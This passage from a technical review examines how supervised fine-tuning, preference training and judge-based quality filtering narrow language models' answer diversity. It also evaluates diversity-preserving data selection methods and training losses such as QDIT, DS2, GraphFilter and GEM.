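The 38% loss for Instruct is measured from the base model, but its SFT began with Think's version, which had already lost 62%. Training on broader data therefore restored some variety, raising it from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's greater loss at this stage as uniform across all 15 tasks, but their detailed results show it on 13. Instruct was less varied than Think on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, and on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

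DPO then removed most of the diversity that Instruct had regained. For summaries of XSum news articles, the base model's semantic diversity was 0.451. After SFT it was 0.090 for Think and 0.282 for Instruct, but DPO reduced Instruct's to 0.083. Karouzos and colleagues explain that Think's answers were already so similar that DPO had little variety left to remove. They conclude that the data affects when a model loses variety and how sharply, but not how much variety it has in the end.

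Even if a developer keeps unusual answers in the demonstrations, later training on preferences could remove their effect. Comparing only finished assistants could therefore miss an effect that filtering had at the supervised fine-tuning stage.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to its two related teacher models, whose narrow range of answers it learned to reproduce. The same explanation would apply to a model trained on data narrowed by a filter.

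The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's variety, but they were much less reliable. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model and 80% for Instruct.

### Wrong answers and narrowing among right ones

Some lost variety is welcome. If a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and 15 are wrong, training that removes the wrong ones should make the rest more alike. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured semantic diversity twice, once over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and once over the correct ones ($D_c$). The share of the loss that comes from narrowing among correct answers is

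$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}.$$

For Think on IFEval, $D_a$ fell from 0.349 to 0.196 and $D_c$ fell from 0.333 to 0.187. These are drops of 0.153 and 0.146, so about 95% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers. The paper's text gives 83.4% for IFEval, and its other percentages also differ from what its published averages imply.

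| Task | Narrowing among correct answers, as stated | Same share, calculated from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

The calculated ranges cover the finished Think and Instruct models, except on HumanEval, where they cover Instruct only. Averaging over prompts or models differently might explain some of the differences. For MBPP, the stated 38% matches the share due to wrong answers in Instruct, as calculated from the averages, so the text may have swapped the two parts. In both columns, narrowing accounts for most of the loss on IFEval and very little of it on HumanEval.

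IFEval counts an answer as correct if it meets the stated constraints, such as a word limit, even if the answer is otherwise poor. Part of the narrowing there may therefore be an improvement that the check can't detect. On the two programming tasks, a prompt contributes to $D_c$ only if a model solved it at least twice, and the base model's programs were correct less than a fifth of the time. The base model's $D_c$ therefore comes from fewer problems, probably easier ones, on which correct programs may differ less. That would make the narrowing look smaller than it was.

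Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much correct programs differ in structure, using the proportion of small fragments that two programs' syntax trees do not share. On MBPP, this proportion fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it stayed at 0.59 for Instruct and fell to 0.53 for Think. Training clearly made correct programs more alike on MBPP, while on HumanEval it mainly removed faulty ones.

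Narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. The most common answer was often the misconception.

### Stories and contested questions

Stories can't be checked for correctness, so the creative writing results don't separate any loss of bad stories from any loss of good ones. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9 on average, compared with 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, still preferred a finished model's story to the base model's in about 97% of comparisons. Each comparison used one story from each model, so the judgments didn't account for how similar a model's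 stories were to one another.

The wording of the stories became more varied while their meaning became less varied. For Think, the measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the wording measure rose from 0.43 to about 0.58 in both finished models. It fell on some tasks, including GSM8K and the XSum summaries, and part of the rise in stories may come from less repetition than in the base model. A count of distinct words, like the one SCAR's developers applied to their training data, can therefore rise while the variety of ideas falls.

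The results were similar on PRISM's prompts about values and controversial subjects, where people reasonably disagree. Semantic diversity fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both finished models, Think and Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The contradiction measure fell much less, from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct.

So Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, although they were close in meaning by the other measure. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different opinions on different attempts or was merely inconsistent. They also point out that their measures capture how much answers differ but not whose views disappear. Sixteen versions of one opinion could look varied, and a few answers written in a uniform style could cover the main positions fairly.

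### How far the Olmo results apply

A base model is a useful starting point for measuring change, but some of its variety may come from unacceptable answers, such as rambling or continuing the prompt with another question. A 62% loss of variety relative to the base model therefore doesn't mean that 62% of the acceptable variety was lost. Skobelev and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with people's survey answers and programs.

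The sampling temperature probably makes the losses in diversity look slightly too small. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, but the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, where its average semantic diversity was 0.37 instead of 0.32. Six of the test sets also overlapped noticeably with the training data, though the researchers found similar patterns on the others.

Think and Instruct differ in format as well as data, since Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. To test whether this format made the answers uniform, Karouzos and colleagues had Think skip the reasoning. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the cause lies in the trained weights. Their figures support this on 12 of the tasks, where variety rose slightly at most.

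Semantic diversity rose a great deal on the three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, and the judge preferred them to the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. The additional variety may have been mostly bad summaries, but the claim that no diversity recovered is too strong.

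The study's main limit as evidence on filtering is that it never varies a judge's cutoff. Think and Instruct had different teachers, starting points and kinds of example, and Instruct's data included calls to outside software. Any of these differences could explain why one lost more variety at SFT than the other. At the DPO stage, Instruct's data included some pairs that a GPT model had judged. But Instruct also entered that stage with more variety to lose, so its larger drop can't be attributed to the judge. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the make-up of the data determines the loss of variety, but their comparison shows only that the two vary together. They list direct tests of the data as future work.

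### Uniform teachers as a rival explanation

Demonstrations that all come from one model may be uniform even before filtering. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested the effect of the number of teacher models without using a quality filter. They took the prompts from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, and paired them with the original human answers, answers from a single Llama 3.1 model, or answers from four models of similar size. They then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which had already been trained as assistants.

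The human answers were much shorter than the models' answers (average length 79 compared with 243) and shared fewer words and phrases with one another. They were only slightly more varied in meaning, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.95 on a measure like the semantic diversity above. However, that measure compared sentences from across the dataset, and sentences on unrelated topics differ in meaning whoever writes them, so it is weak evidence of how many ways a model would answer one question.

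To see how fine-tuning had changed the models, Schaffelder and Gatt had each of them answer about 1,500 held-out prompts and measured the perplexity of the answers under the original Llama model. The table shows the cases where the teachers were about the same size as the model being trained.

| Source of the training answers | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
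| One Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training Llama on one model's answers made its output more predictable to the original Llama, while training it on answers from four models or from people made its output less predictable. The versions trained on four models' answers also predicted people's answers better than those trained on one model's. Schaffelder and Gatt take this as evidence that using several teacher models can reduce the narrowing that a single teacher causes.

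The perplexities are limited evidence of variety, because a model that always gave the same answer would also score highly if the original Llama found that answer unlikely. In the table's single-teacher cases, the model was also learning from its own answers, so training had little to change. The four-teacher data came from more models, including unfamiliar ones. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from that of other differences, such as response style. They found a smaller effect on variety of meaning than on variety of wording.

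The number of teachers is therefore a plausible cause of some uniformity, but this experiment does not show that it could produce the large semantic differences in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues still recommend using several models instead of one or two when variety matters.

The source of the data also affected how the Llama models judged text. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model preferred its own summaries to other writers' by 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no preference. This fell to 0.19 after training on one model's answers, 0.16 after training on four models' answers, and −0.01 after training on answers written by people. A judge trained on narrow data may therefore favor a narrower range of answers, and would then do so when filtering the next dataset.

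Filtering can reduce the effective number of teachers, which is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly drawn answers come from the same teacher. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of answers from four models, and a judge accepts 40% of one model's answers but only 10% of each of the others'. The favoured model then supplies 57% of the kept data, and the effective number of teachers falls from 4 to about 2.6. This could happen even if the judge never compared two answers from the same teacher. In Alpaca, all the answers came from text-davinci-003, so AlpaGasus's filter could only narrow the range of a single teacher's answers.

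### Testing the filter itself

The most direct test would fine-tune the same base model on two equal-sized subsets of one pool of demonstrations, one containing those a judge scored highest and the other chosen at random. Researchers would then sample many answers to every test prompt and compare how much each model's answers varied. A limited search found no such experiment, though that is weak evidence that none exists.

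The AlpaGasus and SCAR studies trained models on both filtered and unfiltered data, but neither appears to report how much a model's answers differed when it was given the same prompt repeatedly. Necula and colleagues warn that filtering can implicitly favour some styles of answer over others, but they did not test whether it makes a model's answers more alike.

In the worked example with 70% house-style and 30% unusual answers, the filter raised the collision probability from 0.58 to 0.85. Sampling 16 answers to each of 500 such prompts would be enough to measure a change of that size, because the sampling error in the average would be only about 0.004. Differences between training runs would probably cause more error, because a model trained on a small dataset can become narrower or broader by chance. Researchers would therefore need several random subsets and several runs on each.

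A difference between the two models could still come from the instructions. If the judge had removed most requests for advice, the filtered model might give uniform advice because it was trained on few examples of it. A pool with several answers to every instruction would avoid this problem. Both subsets could then contain the same instructions, with answers chosen by the judge in one and at random in the other. The researchers would also have to check which answers were acceptable, as Karouzos and colleagues did on their six tasks, so that removing errors did not count as a loss of variety.

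If the pool came from several teachers, a third subset could match the judge's mix of teachers but choose each teacher's answers at random. If the model trained on this subset gave answers as uniform as those of the model trained on the judge's choices, the judge would have narrowed the data mainly by favouring certain teachers, and a developer could restore much of the variety by fixing each teacher's share. If its answers were more varied, the judge would also have been rejecting each teacher's unusual answers.

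## Filters designed to keep acceptable variety

A developer can keep a quality filter and still try to limit how much variety it removes. Researchers have tried changing the selection rule, the judge's scores, the question they ask the judge, the property they measure, and the training loss. Most of these changes protect diversity across prompts, so the training data still covers many topics, but few protect different answers to the same request.

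| What the developer changes | Variety it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Selection rule: reward coverage of the pool as well as quality | topics |
| Scores: correct the judge's errors and favour rare examples | topics, and some answers |
| Rating question: use several explicit rules | neither directly |
| Standard: accept every answer that is good enough | answers |
| Measurement: count different tokens in the answers | wording across the dataset |
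| Measurement: penalise repeated phrases | wording within each answer |
| Training loss: take less probability from alternatives | answers |

### Trading quality against coverage

Deita only skips near copies of demonstrations it has already selected. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, give credit for representing the whole pool. Their method, QDIT, measures how well a selection $A$ covers a pool $V$ by

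$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two instructions' embeddings. Coverage is high when every instruction in the pool has a close match in the selection. QDIT adds one demonstration at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

$$f(a \mid A) = (1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a),$$

where $q$ is the quality score. With $\alpha = 1$, coverage has no effect and QDIT selects by quality alone, as AlpaGasus does.

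The five demonstrations from the Deita example can illustrate this with new, invented quality scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the two requests for a sorting program have a similarity of 0.9, the two replies to the parent share one instruction (similarity 1), and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a budget of three, the values of $f$ are:

| Demonstration | Quality | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
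|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | 0.90 | 1.55, selected | | |
| Reworded sorting program | 0.85 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Bulleted advice for the parent | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.25, selected | |
| Birthday message | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70, selected |
| Chess-club reply to the parent | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

Selecting by quality alone would have kept both programs and the bulleted advice. QDIT replaces the second program with the birthday message but still leaves out the chess-club reply. QDIT compares only instructions, so once the bulleted advice is selected, a second answer to the same instruction adds no coverage. It therefore preserves variety in topics, but between two answers to the same instruction it always selects the one with the higher score.

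Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations from each of three large pools, 3,000 from Alpaca, and 1,000 from Dolly. Claude 2 compared the models' answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, and each method received a score based on wins minus losses. QDIT scored 4.2% higher on average than selection by quality alone, and 6.3% higher on the hardest tenth of the prompts. On those prompts, quality selection did worse than random selection for two of the five pools.

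One example suggests why coverage helps. When asked for ideas for a short video, the model trained on the highest-quality data repeated the user's requirements. The QDIT model, whose training data included a similar request about a nutrition video, made useful suggestions.

QDIT did not help in every case. On one of the large pools, it did slightly worse than quality selection on the hardest prompts. With Alpaca, random selection had the best average on benchmarks with fixed answers, at 52.2 compared with 51.4 for QDIT and 49.6 for quality alone. Results also dropped sharply when Bukharin and colleagues gave quality very little weight ($\alpha = 0.1$). They also tried a variant much like Deita's near-duplicate step, and it often did much worse on the hardest prompts. Once the scores and embeddings exist, QDIT selects 10,000 demonstrations in less than ten minutes on one GPU.

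*The Best of Both Worlds* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by wording instead of embeddings. Its method, GraphFilter, splits each instruction into single words and two- or three-word phrases, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the pool. It multiplies each instruction's total weight by a quality score and selects the demonstration with the highest product. It then stops counting the words and phrases in that instruction, so similar instructions lose priority.

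GraphFilter selected 10,000 demonstrations from a pool of 300,000. Llama 3 8B trained on them averaged 48.0 over six benchmarks, compared with 46.6 for AlpaGasus-style selection, 46.4 for Deita and 45.5 for random selection. GraphFilter took 2.5 hours, while scoring the pool took about 32 hours for AlpaGasus and 23 for Deita.

When Wu and colleagues applied GraphFilter to the answers instead of the instructions, the average score fell to 44.7, below random selection. Their measure of varied vocabulary rose only from 71.7 to 73.6 for the answers, all of which had been written by one model. For the instructions, it fell from 102.4 to 90.2. The lower score may therefore reflect the loss of varied instructions rather than any harm from varied answers.

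GraphFilter's quality score can favor irrelevant answers as well as original ones. It divides an answer's perplexity given the instruction by its perplexity without the instruction, so it is high when the instruction does little to make the answer more predictable. Wu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of a relevant, informative answer. They also found that a method selecting only for varied topics did badly when it selected few examples, which they attribute to the poor quality of some of those examples.

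### Correcting the judge's scores

Pang and colleagues keep the ranking but try to correct the scores first. Their method, DS2, describes a judge's errors with a transition matrix $T$, where

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives score } j \mid \text{true score is } i).$$

A perfect judge's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The true scores are unknown, so DS2 estimates the matrix from disagreements between similar demonstrations. It embeds each instruction and answer together, and assumes that a demonstration has the same true score as its two nearest neighbours.

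For a simple example, suppose a judge only labels demonstrations good or bad, and mislabels each with the same probability $e$, independently of the others. Two neighbours then get different labels with probability $2e(1-e)$. If 18% of neighbouring pairs have different labels, the error rate must be 10%, assuming the judge is right more often than wrong. DS2 has to estimate a matrix of error rates for scores from 0 to 5, so it uses patterns of agreement among three neighbours instead of two.

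The matrix gives the number of errors to expect at each score but doesn't identify them. If it implies that 20% of the demonstrations rated 2 are misrated, DS2 takes the 20% whose neighbours' scores agree least with a 2 and changes each one's score to the most common score among its neighbours.

Finally, DS2 sorts the demonstrations by corrected score and then by rarity, which it measures by how far a demonstration's embedding lies from the others. Thousands of demonstrations share each whole-number score, so rarity can decide many places in the selection. But a rare demonstration with a score of 3 still ranks below a common one with a 4.

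DS2 can keep some unusual answers that would otherwise be filtered out. If the chess-club reply scored 2 and its nearest neighbours scored 4, the correction might raise it to 4. But if those neighbours were also short, personal replies that the judge had marked down, all the scores would agree and DS2 would find no error. Pang and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true score, not on the demonstration's content. A judge that prefers a particular style breaks this assumption, so DS2 is better at correcting erratic scores than consistent bias.

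Comparing scores with human ratings may not reveal the bias either. In one example from Pang and colleagues, the task was to write a sentence about a canoe, a lake and rising, and the answer was "girl paddling canoe on a lake as the sun rises." GPT-4 gave it a 5, but the human rating was 3, with the explanation that the answer was decent but lacked detail. Correcting GPT-4's score to match the human rating would make this short answer less likely to survive filtering.

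Training on 10,000 demonstrations chosen by DS2 gave better benchmark results than training on the whole pool of 300,000. With 1,000 demonstrations, DS2 matched or beat LIMA's hand-picked set. These results concern the quality of the answers, not their variety.

### Several rules instead of one overall score

An overall score doesn't show why an answer lost marks. With separate rules for correctness, relevance and detail, a developer could at least see that a short answer failed only on detail, and ignore that rule where brevity is acceptable.

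Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of LLM Fine-Tuning Data Based on Orthogonal Rules*, had GPT-4 propose 50 rules for a task and then checked them by hand. Llama 3 8B scored a sample of 10,000 texts on each rule, from 0 to 1. The researchers used these scores to pick ten rules that overlapped as little as possible. Rules that reward depth, completeness and elaboration, for example, might all measure length, so averaging them would count a preference for length three times.

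They tested the method on general web text, not on instructions with answers. They selected 20,000 of a million texts for each of four subjects and trained a model on them. Average scores were 1.9 to 2.7 points higher than when the same judge selected texts by one overall score. An earlier set of four fixed rules did worse than the overall score in all four subjects, so explicit rules help only if they suit the task.

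The method still averages the ten scores into one, so a low score for detail can lower the average of a correct answer. It then draws texts at random instead of taking the highest-scoring ones. The chance of drawing a text with average score $v$ is proportional to $e^{v/\tau}$, with $\tau = 1$ by default. Since $v$ lies between 0 and 1, a text with a perfect score is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of zero. This preserves a good deal of variety, but it also admits many texts that the judge scored poorly.

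### A pass mark instead of a ranking

A developer can filter answers with a pass mark instead of a ranking. The judge decides only whether each answer is correct and meets the request, and the developer chooses at random among those that pass. With a ranking, the developer takes the highest-scoring answers until the budget runs out.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 acceptable answers to one kind of request, 700 in the house style and 300 unusual. The judge gives top marks to half of the house-style answers (350) and a tenth of the unusual ones (30). A developer who needs 380 demonstrations and ranks by score will take these, so only 7.9% of the training data will be unusual. If the filter instead passes every acceptable answer and the developer draws 380 at random, about 114 will be unusual, the same 30% as in the pool. An unusual answer then has to be good enough to pass, but it doesn't have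 to score higher than a more detailed answer.

The disadvantage is that wrong answers that barely pass are as likely to be selected as excellent ones. If the pool also contained 200 wrong answers and the judge passed 20 of them, the random draw would include about seven, all of which a ranking might have excluded.

AlpaGasus's looser cutoff of 4.0 was close to a pass mark, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether it made the model's answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues trained on programs that had passed a contest's automatic judge, but did not compare them with a ranked selection. None of the studies discussed here compares a pass mark with a ranking on the same pool, so the advantage of a pass mark remains an inference.

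Keeping acceptable variety also depends on the judge passing unusual answers as readily as ordinary ones. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which a filter for linguistic acceptability made a model lose diversity faster during repeated training. Mitchell attributes this to the filter keeping conventional text and discarding inventive text. A minimum standard for accuracy and following instructions would at least avoid testing explicitly for conventional language.

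### Varied tokens in the answers

Most diversity methods examine instructions, although training teaches the model to predict answers. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues compared controlling variety by topic, by descriptive tag and by token, in both instructions and answers. They began with 117,000 instructions and had Llama 3.1 70B Nemotron write a new answer to each, so that the answers would be similar in quality.

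For the token method, they counted only tokens that appeared between 10 and 500 times. More common tokens were mostly function words and word fragments, while rarer ones were often names or typing errors. They then built datasets of equal size with fewer or more of these tokens, trained Llama 2 7B on each, and used Nemotron to compare the models' answers with those of a baseline model. The table shows how much the fitted score changed between the least and most varied datasets, in points on a scale where 50 means equal to the baseline.

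| Dataset size | Topics in instructions | Tags in instructions | Tokens in instructions | Tokens in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +10.1 |

Varied tokens in the answers had the largest benefit at every size. Longer answers contain more tokens, and among the datasets of 10,000, answer length correlated with the score more strongly than any measure of diversity did. But the benefit remained when the researchers kept all answers close to 500 tokens, so length can't explain all of it.

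It is less clear that the benefit came from varied ideas. Counts of words, unlike counts of the model's own tokens, had no clear relationship with the score, and more varied ideas should have shown up in both. The varied datasets may also have covered more topics, since different subjects need different vocabulary. Nemotron both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it may have favoured models that had learned more of its vocabulary.

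The experiment measured how good the trained models' answers were, not how much their answers to one prompt differed. A dataset could contain many different tokens and still have every answer in the same format. Still, the result suggests that a developer can make the wording of answers more varied without lowering their ratings. Wu and colleagues' test on answers had seemed to cast doubt on this.

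### Filtering out repeated phrases

Mitchell's filter addresses the repetition that builds up when a model trains repeatedly on its own text. It needs no judge and no model, because it measures how often a document repeats its own phrases. For a document of $n$ words, the estimated entropy rate is

$$\hat H_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i},$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word $i$ that has not already appeared. Repetition makes these phrases longer and lowers the estimate. In a text of eight different words, every $\Lambda_i$ is 1 and the estimate is 3 bits per word. If the text is the same two words four times over, it falls below 2. Eight unrelated words in a meaningless order would also get 3, so the measure can't distinguish inventive writing from nonsense.

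In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 80 long documents on 40 topics in each of six rounds, and Mitchell used 40 of them to train the model for the next round. Mitchell chose the 40 documents at random in one version, chose those with the highest $\hat H_K$ in another, and chose those where the model's own next-token probabilities were most spread out in a third.

| Measure | Random | Model's own probabilities | Entropy-rate filter |
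|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate, bits per word | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word phrases | baseline | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | baseline | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | baseline | −3% | −19% |

The entropy-rate filter was significantly better than random selection on all four measures. The filter based on the model's own probabilities significantly improved only the entropy rate. After one round of training, those probabilities varied so little between documents that they were almost useless for ranking. A filter that removed documents with many repeated four-word phrases had no detectable benefit, so targeting repetition is not enough by itself.

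To check whether the filter was selecting nonsense, Mitchell had GPT-4o-mini rate all 240 final documents from 1 to 5, with no indication of which version had produced each one. Average coherence was 2.35 with the entropy-rate filter and 2.20 with random selection, a difference that was not quite significant ($p = 0.058$). The filtered model also followed instructions slightly better, scoring 3.23 compared with 3.00 ($p = 0.020$). The extra variety therefore did not visibly reduce coherence, although coherence was poor in every version.

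Filtering did not protect the model's other abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% in all three versions. The versions were also almost identical on a measure based on embeddings, which suggests that the gains were in wording rather than meaning.

The filter examines each document separately, so it would keep two identical essays if neither repeated itself. Mitchell recommends removing near copies first. The estimate is also unreliable for short texts, and the validation tests excluded documents under 1,500 words and used only the first 1,500 words of the rest. This makes the filter a poor fit for typical assistant answers and no help with replies of only a few sentences.

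### Training losses that spare the alternatives

A developer can also leave the filtered data unchanged and adjust how strongly the model imitates it. The ordinary loss keeps taking probability from every alternative to the recorded token. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues propose a training method called GEM. In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the model's most probable token, and it stops once that token is the recorded one.

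In the paper's coffee-and-tea illustration of the ordinary loss, four tokens start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the recorded one. From the same start, the simplest form of GEM would stop at about 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 if the training steps were small. The model could then produce the recorded token or any of the others.

The general method lowers each alternative token's score in proportion to $f(j)^{1/\beta}$, where $f(j)$ is the token's current probability. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary loss. A smaller $\beta$ concentrates the reduction on the most probable alternatives, so uncommon continuations lose less. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first step in the example lowers the fourth token's score in proportion to 0.03 instead of 0.1.

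Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it improved results from repeated sampling by 5 points in chat and 8 points in programming compared with the ordinary loss function. It often matched the other methods with half as many samples. It also reduced the alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, by 83%. The gains from repeated sampling suggest that the model's answers to one prompt differed more.

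GEM protects within-prompt diversity directly, so it might offset some of a filter's effect. If the base model would sometimes answer the parent in plain paragraphs, GEM could preserve that behavior even when nearly all the filtered demonstrations are lists. But GEM doesn't distinguish good alternatives from bad ones, so the token left at 0.10 in the example could begin a sensible answer or a false one.

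No training loss can restore an answer that is missing from both the data and the base model. If the filter removed every reply that suggests a chess club, and the base model would almost never suggest one, GEM has no such answer to preserve. The developer would have to put such answers back into the data, for example by collecting them from people or from several teacher models.
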